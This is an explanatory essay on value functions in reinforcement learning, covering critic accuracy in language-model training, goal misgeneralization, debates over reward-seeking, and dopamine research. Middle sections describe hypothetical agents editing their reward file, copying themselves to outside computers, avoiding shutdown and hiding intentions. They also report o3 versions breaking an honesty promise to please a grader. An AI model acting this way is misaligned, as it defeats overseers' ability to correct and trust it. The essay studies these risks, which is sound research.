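Kazemnejad and colleagues measured the critic's accuracy while using PPO to train DeepSeekMath 7B on competition math problems. To estimate the true value of a partial answer, they averaged the rewards from 256 rollouts, with a standard error of at most 0.03. They counted the critic's estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of this average. The critic's accuracy rose during training, but only to 65%. They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did little better than chance.

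A standard check had not revealed the problem. The critics predicted 70–90% of the variation in returns, which would normally suggest they were well trained. But a critic can do well on this measure by telling easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't tell a good next step from a bad one.

The team's own method, VinePPO, keeps the rest of PPO but replaces the critic with the average result of nine rollouts from each step. These estimates were correct 70–90% of the time. Nine rollouts give only a rough estimate when the model is about equally likely to succeed or fail, but an accurate one when either outcome is almost certain. VinePPO took about two-thirds as long as PPO to reach PPO's best accuracy with the 7-billion-weight model, and about a third as long with a smaller one. Better value estimates therefore improved training, even though the learned critic was poor at providing them.

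### Why training can work without one

One reason is that a critic often adds little. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in a model's reasoning hardly change its chance of solving the problem. When computing power is plentiful, a developer can also average away much of the noise by sampling more answers.

In *VALUE-GRADIENT HYPOTHESIS OF RL FOR LLMS*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) propose a deeper reason. To update a model, the training program works backward through the calculations that produced its answer. Language models calculate each token partly from their internal representations of earlier tokens, through attention, so the backward pass also adjusts those representations according to their effect on later tokens. In an idealized model where every choice is continuous, they show that the signal behind these adjustments equals, on average, the value gradient,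 which is how fast the expected return changes as the state changes. Real models pick separate tokens, and the backward pass can't go through that choice. They derive a limit on the resulting error, which shrinks as the model becomes more certain of its next token.

They used this theory to predict how much models would gain from GRPO. They took 20 pretraining checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 1B and trained each one to copy a label, A, B, C or D, from the prompt. The predicted gains had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the actual gains, which is modest support for the theory. The team calls the setup "partially toy-like", and the answer is a single token, so the experiment doesn't test how credit spreads through a long answer. PPO with a critic uses the same backward pass as GRPO, so a critic might still help even if the hypothesis is right.

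### Critics that reason before scoring

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary critics are inaccurate partly because they do too little computation. An ordinary critic makes its estimate in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Theorists have constructed decision problems whose values a network probably can't calculate this way but could by writing out intermediate steps. These constructions prove only that hard cases exist, so the team also trained real critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights to predict the values of one fixed model, with ten runs for each size. The larger critics were hardly more accurate, and the results varied widely between runs.

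The team's generative critic writes out its reasoning about a partial answer and then gives a score from 0 to 10, which the training program converts to a value between 0 and 1. The critic first learned from examples of such reasoning by GPT-5, then from reinforcement learning with a reward of

1 − (r − v)²

Here r is the reward the answer eventually received and v is the critic's estimate. The expected reward is highest when v equals the true chance of success.

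The critic's prompt also includes the size and recent success rate of the model being evaluated, because a value depends on the policy. Without further training, GPT-5 was a poor critic, with a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained critic, which has only 8 billion weights. GPT-5 had too little information about how this particular model would continue.

The generative critic's errors fell as it grew larger, and it was better at ranking possible next steps:

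| Number of candidate steps | Chance of picking the best | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 33% |

The model trained with a generative critic did slightly better, averaging 51.9% on six math benchmarks, compared with 50.2% for GRPO and 50.4% for PPO with an ordinary critic. Most of the gain came from two of the six benchmarks. Each round of training took about 2.1 times as much computing as standard PPO, so the experiment doesn't show that a generative critic is the best use of that computing.

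Other researchers have changed the form of the critic's output. *TPPO* (2026) cites recent work that applies the interval method from *Stop Regressing* to PPO critics for language models. *TPPO* instead has each token add to or subtract from a running total, which it converts into a probability of success.

### Critics that see the solution

In work from the French company Mistral AI, Venkatraman and colleagues give the critic information that the policy doesn't have, such as the correct answer. The finished model runs without the critic, so it doesn't need this information. The critic's absence from the finished model is also relevant to whether a critic can hold an agent's goals.

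The extra information given to the critic must not depend on the token being evaluated. A reference solution and the other answers in a group meet this condition, but the final reward of the answer containing that token does not. If the critic received that reward as input, it could predict 0 for every failed answer and 1 for every correct one, and with λ = 1 every advantage would be 0.

The team trained models with 4 billion weights on reasoning puzzles, predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and Sudoku. In all four experiments, the critic with extra information led to the highest training reward. The gain over an ordinary critic was largest in Sudoku, where the critic saw the completed grid. Without the grid, a critic has to solve much of the puzzle to judge a single move. In the programming task, the critic saw only the other three answers in the group and their rewards, so the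 method can help even without a reference solution. An ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average on this task.

A second method, TETHER, mixes the two kinds of estimate:

baseline = (1 − w) × average reward of the other answers + w × critic's estimate

In the worked example, the other three answers have an average reward of 0.67, and the critic's estimate before step 3 is 0.2. With w = 0.5, the baseline is 0.43 and the advantage of step 3 is −0.43. The weight w starts at 0. After each batch, the program moves w toward the value that would have best predicted the rewards, so the critic's estimate gets more weight only as it becomes more accurate. In its own experiments, TETHER beat an ordinary critic on all four tasks. It beat the group average on two, tied on one and lost on Sudoku.

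These results come from two or three runs per method. The critics also used extra computing that the team did not give to GRPO.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

At least two developers have described using critics to train recent models. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method, SAO, is used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion weights from the Chinese company Z.ai.

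SAO uses a critic mainly for practical reasons. When a model works as an agent, for example fixing bugs in a large program, some attempts take far longer than others. GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group, and by then the policy may have changed. SAO makes one attempt per prompt and trains on it as soon as it finishes, so it needs a critic because it has no group of attempts to compare.

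The team made the critic more reliable in several ways. They pretrained it on more data and updated it twice for each update of the policy. They froze its attention layers, which had been making training unstable. They also calculated TD errors only between tokens the model wrote, skipping the text its tools returned.

In tests with a 30-billion-parameter model, SAO scored 97.3% on the 2025 AIME math competition, compared with 93.5% for a version of GRPO with the same stabilizing changes to the policy update. The difference is about one problem in 30, but SAO also led by about 4 points on three other math benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, SAO scored 29.8% and GRPO 27.0%. Replacing SAO's critic with an average of recent rewards for the same prompt reduced its AIME score to 79.8%.

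*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives similar reasons for choosing PPO for a coding agent. One session can split into several pieces with different starting points, which makes it hard to form fair groups. A critic can also attribute a failure to a particular bad step, such as a faulty tool call, and it can use information that the policy lacks, including final rewards and test outcomes. Under Venkatraman and colleagues' condition, this information could bias the updates if the critic is given the results of the attempt it is evaluating.

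### Does a critic only save time?

In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, predicted that value functions would make reinforcement learning more efficient. But he thought that anything developers can do with a value function, "you can do without, just more slowly". He dismissed DeepSeek's objection that values are too hard to learn, calling it a "lack of faith in deep learning". He also likened human emotions to a value function.

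Wei and colleagues, at the company Scale AI, ran the most direct test of the efficiency claim. They compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and varied the batch size, which is the number of attempts behind each update. They measured how closely an update points in the direction that would most increase the expected reward, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On average, this is about

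c / √(1 + ν/B)

B is the batch size (the number of attempts per update), ν (nu) measures the noise, and c is the score the method would reach with unlimited data. A critic usually reduces ν, but if λ is below 1, the critic's errors also reduce c. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 400. With 100 attempts per update, PPO scores 0.57 and GRPO scores 0.45. With 4,000, PPO scores 0.79 and GRPO scores 0.95. Their scores are equal at about 430 attempts per update.

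The training runs mostly followed this pattern:

| Task | Small batches | Large batches |
|---|---|---|
| Math problems, 3-billion-weight model | Best PPO version ahead by 1.9–2.7 points (4 and 16 attempts) | GRPO level or ahead (1,024 and 4,096 attempts) |
| Computer tasks in a terminal, 4-billion-weight model | PPO ahead by up to 5.9 points (128 and 512 attempts) | Within 0.6 points (2,048 attempts) |

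On the terminal tasks, the critic saved computing only when each update used fewer attempts. PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 hours of GPU time instead of 342. With 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computing. Each terminal result comes from a single training run. SAO's tests used 128 attempts per update, where Wei and colleagues would expect a critic to help.

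The critic was more useful in longer tasks. In a simulated pendulum task with 5 actions per episode, GRPO overtook a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic once the batch size reached 4. When episodes had 200 actions, GRPO needed a batch size of 65,536 to do so. In a harder task, controlling a running robot for 200 actions, PPO versions that relied less on the critic still outperformed GRPO at 65,536, the largest batch size tested.

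These results support Sutskever's claim about efficiency when the critic is accurate and attempts are scarce. In VinePPO, however, training was faster without the learned critic.

The claim that training without a critic can reach the same results, only more slowly, is harder to test. It fits the ties at large batch sizes and the theory that GRPO's updates point in roughly the right direction on average. Shan and colleagues found that GRPO leveled off while their method kept improving, but a larger batch might have raised that plateau. On the long robot task, matching the critic's results without one would take more than 65,536 attempts per update, which would be impractical if each attempt took a language model an hour.

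Slower learning can also lead to worse results when the task keeps changing. Hou and colleagues simulated users whose preferred writing style changed twice during training. The model with a critic adapted quickly, while one that used an average of recent rewards instead took longer and settled at a lower reward. They could not use GRPO because the simulation allowed only one attempt per prompt.

The main advantage Sutskever described is that a model could learn from abandoning an approach after a thousand steps, before it finishes its answer, just as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. None of these experiments tests this, because their critics score only finished attempts. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that future critics could provide a training signal for unfinished attempts, which would matter most for agents whose tasks take hours or days.

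## What an agent pursues when it acts on learned values

A chatbot runs without the critic that helped train it, whereas KataGo uses its value network before every move. So does AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. AlphaZero's search favors moves with high estimated values and adds a bonus for moves it has explored less. It estimates a move's value by averaging the network's outputs for the positions that move leads to.

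When an agent uses a learned value function to choose its actions, it pursues whatever the function scores highly, even where the scores are wrong. When the value function is used only in training, its errors affect behavior only by shaping the policy, which may have learned to pursue something other than what the function scores highly. Much of the disagreement over whether AI systems will pursue reward arises because people have different designs in mind.

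### Two gaps between intention and action

Steven Byrnes, who works on how to give AI systems the motives their designers intend, expects the most powerful future systems to be planners. *The technical alignment problem* (Byrnes 2022, revised 2026) describes an agent that thinks of a plan, predicts its consequences with a learned model of the world, scores it with a learned value function, and carries it out if it scores well. The agent uses the reward function, which the designers write, only afterwards, to update its values by something like TD learning.

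Such an agent can depart from its designers' wishes in two ways:

- Outer misalignment is a gap between the reward and what the designers want. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call the resulting behavior specification gaming. A student who gets rewards for good homework, for example, may copy someone else's answers.
- Inner misalignment is a gap between the learned value of a plan and the reward the plan would actually bring.

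Byrnes borrowed these terms from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), where inner alignment concerns an optimizer that arises inside a trained network. In Byrnes's version, the inner gap is value error measured on plans instead of states.

Some inner gap is unavoidable because the two functions take different inputs. In an earlier essay, *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes points out that a reward function may check only whether someone has pressed a button or whether a math answer is correct. The value function scores any concept in the agent's model of the world, including ones that no reward has ever followed. For example, a person can like or dislike the idea that the universe is infinite.

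Many value functions can fit the same history of rewards. Suppose an agent receives a negative reward each time someone catches it lying. Its experience fits both a low value for lying and a low value for getting caught. These two value functions differ only when the agent considers a lie that nobody could detect. A planner is useful because it produces new plans, but past rewards provide the least evidence about the value of those plans.

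Byrnes's clearest example of an inner gap is that many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would bring a large reward, but they act on the learned value of the plan to take it, which is low. Some alcoholics go further and change their future rewards to suit their present values by taking disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. This seems wise to the person doing it, but to a programmer who had chosen the reward function, it would look like an agent tampering with its training. The example assumes that human brains learn values from reward in this way, which is a separate question.

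### What agents learned when a coin was always by a wall

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that keep their skills in a new environment but use them for the wrong goal. They trained agents with PPO on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent dodges obstacles to reach a coin that gives a reward of 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

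The researchers then examined the critic and the actor separately. They compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent that acted on those estimates would have stopped there. But in all 114 cases where the trained agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

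The designers wanted the agent to get the coin, the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, and the actor had learned to go right. These goals coincide on every training level, so training could not reveal the difference. The result also shows why reading a PPO agent's goals from its critic can be misleading, since a planner with the same critic would have gone to the wall and stayed there.

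In another test, the agent had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so keys were scarce and worth looking for. When the researchers reversed the ratio, half the keys were useless, but the agent had learned to pursue keys as an end in themselves and went out of its way to collect every one before it opened the last chest.

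Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out when training includes too few levels in which pursuing the wrong goal reduces the return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and pursuing the wrong goal reduces the return in only one training level in 1,000. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal then loses at most 0.001 on average. If training can stop whenever the average return is within 0.001 of the best possible, it can produce this agent.

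Their alternative is to minimize the agent's worst regret across levels, where regret is how far the agent's return on a level falls short of the best policy's. A second program searches for levels with high regret. If the agent heads for the corner of a maze and ignores the cheese it should be seeking, the program keeps moving the cheese away from the corner. The researchers proved that a policy whose worst regret is within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best return on any mix of the available levels. In their experiments, agents trained with current versions of this method were more robust than agents trained on random levels, but they still sometimes learned the wrong goal. For the method to work, designers must be able to train the agent in situations that reveal a wrong goal and reward it correctly there.

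Most modern systems go through several stages of training, each with its own reward. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simple version of this by using PPO to train 108 agents to find an object of a particular color and shape in a maze. Most then trained on a second object. The researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects, often ones it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first.

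The agents' choices were consistent enough that the researchers could give each object a single score for each agent and correctly predict the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs they had held back. Agents still pursued goals from the first stage of training after the second, even when the second rewarded something else. If both objects were red, the agent came to value red more and learned less about the second object's shape. Training on the same two objects in the opposite order could therefore produce different preferences. Shape usually influenced their choices more than color did, but an agent that Langosco's team had trained to find yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

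These agents had stable preferences without using a value function, and the latest reward did not determine what they preferred. A model with only a few parameters predicted much of their behavior from their training history, so that history seems to affect their behavior in a regular way.

### Does reward itself become the goal?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that we should not expect agents to pursue reward just because they were trained on it. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, a reward-optimizing robot would rather have its reward button pressed than put trash in a can.

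Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash away. Each update strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognizing trash and moving the arm. If none of those computations concerned the button, the update doesn't strengthen any tendency to seek it. The robot may later learn how the button works but still have no reason to press it. It can predict that pressing the button would train it to press buttons and leave the trash on the floor.

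Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward does not show that they pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, an agent that pursues red objects does as well as one that pursues reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, but people mostly pursue other things. Turner also argues that proofs of convergence to the best policy do not apply to real agents, because they assume the agent keeps trying every action, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

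Turner accepted that AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and plans for the most reward, would seize its reward channel. Turner also thought that some people care about reward for its own sake, and that trained agents might too, to a lesser degree. A 2023 note limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO, though Turner had originally guessed that the main lessons would carry over to other methods. Turner did not analyze training that starts from a language model.

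One of critics' three main replies is that planning agents can be designed to pursue reward. If an agent predicts the total reward of each plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction, it pursues predicted reward whatever its history. As its predictions improve, a learned value function brings an agent closer to this behavior.

Model-free training can also produce a policy that responds to reward as a planner would. When only the left of two levers gives reward, a network without memory learns to pull left, and it keeps pulling left if the reward moves to the right lever after training. A network that can remember its recent pulls and rewards, and that trains on many such switches, learns to look for whichever lever gives reward. After a few unrewarded pulls it changes levers, even though its weights no longer change.

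Finally, developers compare algorithms and keep the ones that obtain more reward, which adds to the selection within each training run. This reply is weaker, because agents with other goals can earn just as much reward in the environments developers use for testing.

| System | What chooses its actions | Whose argument applies |
|---|---|---|
| Policy from PPO or GRPO | The policy, with no critic | Turner's: it may pursue anything that accompanied reward in training |
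| Policy that uses information about what earns reward | The policy, with no critic | The critics': it can track reward even though its training was model-free |
| Planner with a learned value function | A search for plans with high estimated value | Byrnes's: it pursues its learned values, including their errors |
| Planner that predicts reward directly, such as AIXI | A search for plans with high predicted reward | The critics', and Turner agrees |

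Experiments can test whether a language model belongs in the first row or the second. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this at Apollo Research and OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. When the grader, the program that marks a model's work, rewards what the developers intend, a model that pursues the developers' intent behaves the same way as one that pursues a high score. To tell the two apart, the team changed what the models believed about the grader.

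They took two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. The measure is

rate of a style when the grader prefers it and users don't − rate when users prefer it and the grader doesn't

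A positive difference means the model's behavior favors the grader. The team first tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and on short programming tasks the method identified the correct party each time.

Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, taken from different points in its reinforcement learning. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete the job only by breaking that promise.

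| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later versions also sided with the grader more often on average across 14 coding evaluations, while their choices between other parties changed little. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

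These results make it hard to extend Turner's claim to language models, which have learned a great deal about graders before reinforcement learning begins. However, Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more broadly than Turner does. Their definition counts a model as reward-seeking even if it satisfies the grader only to protect some other goal. In the promise task, the model also still did the job, and nobody offered it reward for doing nothing.

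### A plan the agent has never tried

Suppose an agent chooses between two plans by their learned values. The first is an ordinary way of doing its job, which it accurately values at 5. The second is to seize its reward channel by editing the file that records its score. This would bring a reward of 100, but the agent has never done anything like it and values the plan at 0.

The agent does its job. Its estimate for the tampering plan is off by 100, but the agent never chooses that plan, so it never observes an error to learn from. Then it edits the file by accident. With a step size of 0.1, the new value is

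0 + 0.1 × (100 − 0) = 10

This value is more than 5, so the agent edits the file on purpose next time, and the value rises to 19. At this step size, any single reward above 50 would have changed its choice. Good behavior before the accident is therefore weak evidence of what the agent will do after it.

An accident of this kind is likely only if tampering is easy. Suppose tampering takes ten particular actions in a row, and the agent picks at random from ten possible actions a tenth of the time. If it takes the correct actions only when picking at random, each has a probability of 0.01, and the whole sequence has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. If one command could change its score, the agent might issue it within a few hundred steps. A planner can give tampering a high value before it has ever tampered, even by accident, if its value function has learned to score predicted reward highly and its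 model of the world predicts that editing the file will bring reward.

The accident also made the agent's values more accurate, reducing the error from 100 to 90. Byrnes calls the general problem a catch-22. A value function that predicted reward perfectly would assign high value to tampering, and any other value function is by definition misaligned with the reward. Byrnes concludes that designers should judge an update by whether it brings the agent's values closer to what they intended, even if it makes the agent's reward predictions less accurate.

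Turner advises keeping the reward button away from an agent until the agent can understand what pressing it would do. By then, the agent should care about its task and avoid anything that would make it care less, such as pressing the button. But such an agent may also resist its designers' attempts to change its values. A footnote in Turner's essay quotes the researcher Quintin Pope, who thinks an AI would probably want control of the button to prevent unwelcome changes to its values.

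Some plans allow no second attempt. Suppose an agent gives a value of 8 to copying itself onto an outside computer, and its designers have set a penalty of 1,000 for doing so. The agent tries it, and the value becomes

8 + 0.1 × (−1,000 − 8) = −92.8

The penalty teaches the agent never to escape again, but the copy has already escaped. If the plan had included rewriting the reward function, the agent might never have received the penalty. Regret-based training could teach the agent in advance not to escape, but only if the designers simulated the escape and the agent treated the simulation as real.

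### Rewards that adapt to the user

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton propose basing rewards on measurable signals in the world, such as exam results, profits or heart rate, to steer agents that learn mainly from their own experience. A neural network would choose and combine the signals to suit each user's goal. If a user wanted to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's feedback would then adjust the combination, so a little human judgment could guide extensive learning.

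Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that a capable agent could earn these rewards in ways nobody wants, such as attaching the user's step counter to a paint shaker or forcing the user to exercise. Adding feedback to the reward gives the agent a reason to pressure the user for good feedback. Adjusting the combination of signals doesn't help if every combination rewards some kind of harm.

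Even with a good reward, the agent would choose new plans according to its learned values, and the reward could correct a bad choice only after the agent had acted. Developers currently deal with bad behavior by switching the agent off, changing the reward or the environment, and training it again. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent can foresee that developers will do it. An agent that pursues the wrong goal would then plan to avoid being switched off, as it would any other obstacle, and might hide its intentions.

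In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that a system that paid attention to human distress would change its behavior as soon as its paperclip production began to upset people, though he added that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. His answer is reasonable for harm that builds gradually and that people can report, but it does not cover a plan in which the system first disables the feedback.

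Byrnes's claim that every combination of signals is dangerous has less support, since it rests on a few examples and assumes that the agent is extremely capable. Byrnes also accepts that rewards covering only the next hour might avoid much of the danger, but the agent would lose the ability to plan long-term, which was a main attraction of the proposal.

The argument is about future agents that learn mostly by reinforcement. Byrnes thinks today's language models are safer because they get most of their abilities, and much of their good behavior, from imitating human writing. The o3 results suggest that this protection may weaken as developers add more reinforcement learning.

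### Searching for plans selects errors

Maximization bias affects how an agent chooses plans as well as how it learns values. Suppose every available plan is truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate is about 1.5 if the agent compares 10 plans and about 3.2 if it compares 1,000.

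Search is still worthwhile if some plans really are better than others. The last two columns below assume that the true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1.

| Plans compared | All worth 0: best estimate | All worth 0: true value | Plans differ: best estimate | Plans differ: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

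The agent gets only half of what it expects, but it does better the more plans it compares. If it knew how large its errors were, it could correct its expectations by halving every estimate.

Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is a trap, with an estimated value of 100 and a true value of −10, and that the agent always chooses a trap when it encounters one. An agent that compares 10 plans encounters a trap about 1% of the time, and its choices are worth about 1.0 on average. An agent that compares 1,000 plans encounters one about 63% of the time, and its choices are worth about −5.5 on average. KataGo's misjudgment of ring positions was an error of this kind, but its search could sometimes look ahead to the capture. An agent that compares more plans without following their consequences can't discover its error this way.

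Turner objects to building an agent whose only aim is a high score from a grader, meaning any procedure that rates its plans. He illustrates this with a mother who wants her child to work hard. One possible child wants to work hard, while another wants to do whatever the mother would rate as working hard. They behave alike when young, but as the second child grows cleverer, it looks for anything that raises the rating, such as a misleading argument. An agent that wants high ratings can exploit the grader's mistakes, whereas an agent that wants to make diamonds, for example, has a reason to avoid mistakes about which plans produce them. Turner does not object to using a grader in training, or to an agent that uses its own judgment to compare a few plans.

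Some critics reply that designers would still have to give the agent the right values. An agent mistakenly rewarded for pictures of diamonds may become very good at making pictures. Turner answers that slightly wrong values need not lead to disaster, because the agent isn't looking for their flaws. Others reply that a grader only has to withstand the plans an agent can find, which may be far fewer than all possible plans. Critics also point out that comparing only three plans is no protection if the agent learned to produce those three because similar ones had scored well, since the search has then already happened in training.

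The numbers above support Turner's warning about unlimited search, but they don't show that an agent with its own values is safer. That depends on how often each design produces traps, which nobody has measured for advanced planners.

Designers can also add a separate check. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that set targets for themselves and use an estimator to reject targets that are out of reach or come from faulty generalization. If such a check caught 99% of the traps in the example, an agent comparing 1,000 plans would fall into one about 1% of the time instead of 63%. With 100,000 plans, the figure would be 63% again.

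## Testing whether brains store predictions of reward

Byrnes's example of the person who refuses an addictive drug depends on the assumption that brains learn values from reward and act on them. To support that assumption, researchers have to show both that the brain contains a signal that behaves like a TD error and that it stores values that guide choice. Evidence for the signal is not enough, because TD errors in an actor-critic agent train a policy that can then choose actions without using any values, as a chatbot does after training with PPO.

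Most of the evidence concerns dopamine. Neurons in the midbrain release this chemical in many other brain regions, including the striatum, which helps select actions.

### Dopamine and the TD error

Schultz, Dayan and Montague argued for a TD error in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), using recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. At first, the neurons fired a burst when the juice arrived. If a light or tone reliably came before the juice, the burst gradually moved to that cue, as *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* describes. If the juice then didn't come, the neurons fired less than usual at about the time it was due.

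The TD error has the same pattern. Suppose the juice is a reward of 1 that comes one step after the cue, and future rewards are not discounted. The cue comes at unpredictable times, so the value just before it stays near 0.

| | TD error at the cue | TD error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, juice arrives | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| After training, juice arrives | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
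| After training, no juice | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

The signal also seems to change connections in the brain as a teaching signal should. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* reviews evidence that a burst of dopamine strengthens the inputs to striatal neurons that were active just before the burst.

Later recordings suggest that dopamine neurons do not all carry the same error. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020), Dabney and colleagues proposed that some neurons respond more strongly to good surprises and others to bad ones. Suppose a reward is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. If a prediction v moves three times as far after a positive error as after an equal negative one, it settles where 3(1 − v) = v, at 0.75. With the opposite bias, it settles at 0.25. A range of such predictions describes the spread of possible rewards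 as well as their average. In mice that received rewards of varying size, the neurons differed in the reward size at which their response changed from a dip in firing to a burst, and these differences matched their biases.

Dopamine signals also differ in how much they discount later rewards. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that different parts of the rat striatum receive prediction errors with different time horizons. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (2025), Masset and colleagues found that single dopamine neurons in mice discount at different rates, and that a neuron's rate in one task correlates with its rate in another. Several rates give an animal information that one rate can't. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 after two steps and a reward of 1.23 after four steps both have a value of about 0.81,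 but with γ = 0.5, their values are 0.25 and 0.08.

The most direct evidence for stored values comes from *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, which examined neurons in the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum, that influence dopamine neurons. Dopamine strengthens these cells' responses to sights and sounds that came before it, so their activity could represent a learned value, V. When the researchers stimulated the cells, the dopamine response closely matched the current V times γ, minus the previous V. For example, under long, steady stimulation, the response settled below its normal level, and stronger stimulation pushed it lower. The formula predicts this, because a constant V gives an error of −(1 − γ)V.

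This circuit could compute a TD error from a stored prediction, but the stimulation experiment doesn't show that animals choose by comparing such predictions. Recordings alone can't show this either because, as *Dissociable contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction* points out, dopamine responses to a cue correlate both with the reward it predicts and with the actions it prompts.

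### Learning that looks back from the reward

An animal could also learn about rewards by looking for their causes. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that after a reward the animal searches its memory for cues that came before it more often than chance would predict. It can then turn this backward association into a forecast using Bayes' rule:

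P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

In their account, dopamine signals that an event's cause is worth finding. This is true of rewards from the start, and of a cue once the animal has learned that it leads to reward.

The forward and backward associations usually rise and fall together, but an experimenter can change one without changing the other. Suppose a mouse has heard 20 tones, each followed by sugar water.

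| What happens next | Tones followed by sugar | Sugar deliveries preceded by a tone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| 20 more tones without sugar | 50% | 100% |
| 20 more sugar deliveries without a tone | 100% | 50% |

Jeong and colleagues ran both versions while measuring dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice. When they stopped giving sugar after the tone, the mice stopped licking in anticipation, but the tone still produced a dopamine response long afterwards. When they kept the sugar after each tone and added more at random times, the response faded faster. A TD model can also predict some fading in the second case if it assigns a value to the time between tones. The extra sugar raises that value, so the tone brings a smaller increase in value.

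These were two of eleven tests, all of which favored the backward-looking account over a standard TD model. In another, mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, about every 12 seconds on average. The first drops should be the most surprising, so a TD error should start high and shrink slightly. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse, even though the mice licked eagerly from the first drop. In a further test, mice received one cue, then a second cue, then the reward. The researchers suppressed dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. In their TD model, value has to pass back through the second cue, so this should have prevented learning about the first, but every mouse learned the task.

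Defenders of TD can reply that its predictions depend on how the animal divides time into states. Jeong and colleagues accept that some other division might fit their data, but object that a theory that allows any division can't be proved wrong. They tested dopamine release in only one region, although earlier support for TD errors was strongest there.

Qian and colleagues tested the backward-looking account by comparing extra rewards that came without a cue with extra rewards that followed a different cue. Both kinds reduce the share of rewards that the original cue precedes, so the account seems to predict that both would weaken the response to that cue equally. The rewards without a cue weakened it more. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues in reply that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as alike. Every reward in the second condition would then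 still follow what the animal treats as the same cue, which would protect the original association.

The speed at which mice learn also supports the backward-looking account. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* found that the amount mice learn from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. If rewards come a tenth as often, mice learn about ten times as much from each one, so they learn equally fast per hour. TD with a fixed step size would learn more per hour when rewards are more frequent. A TD model could reproduce the result by increasing its step size in proportion to the time between rewards, but that adjustment would need its own justification.

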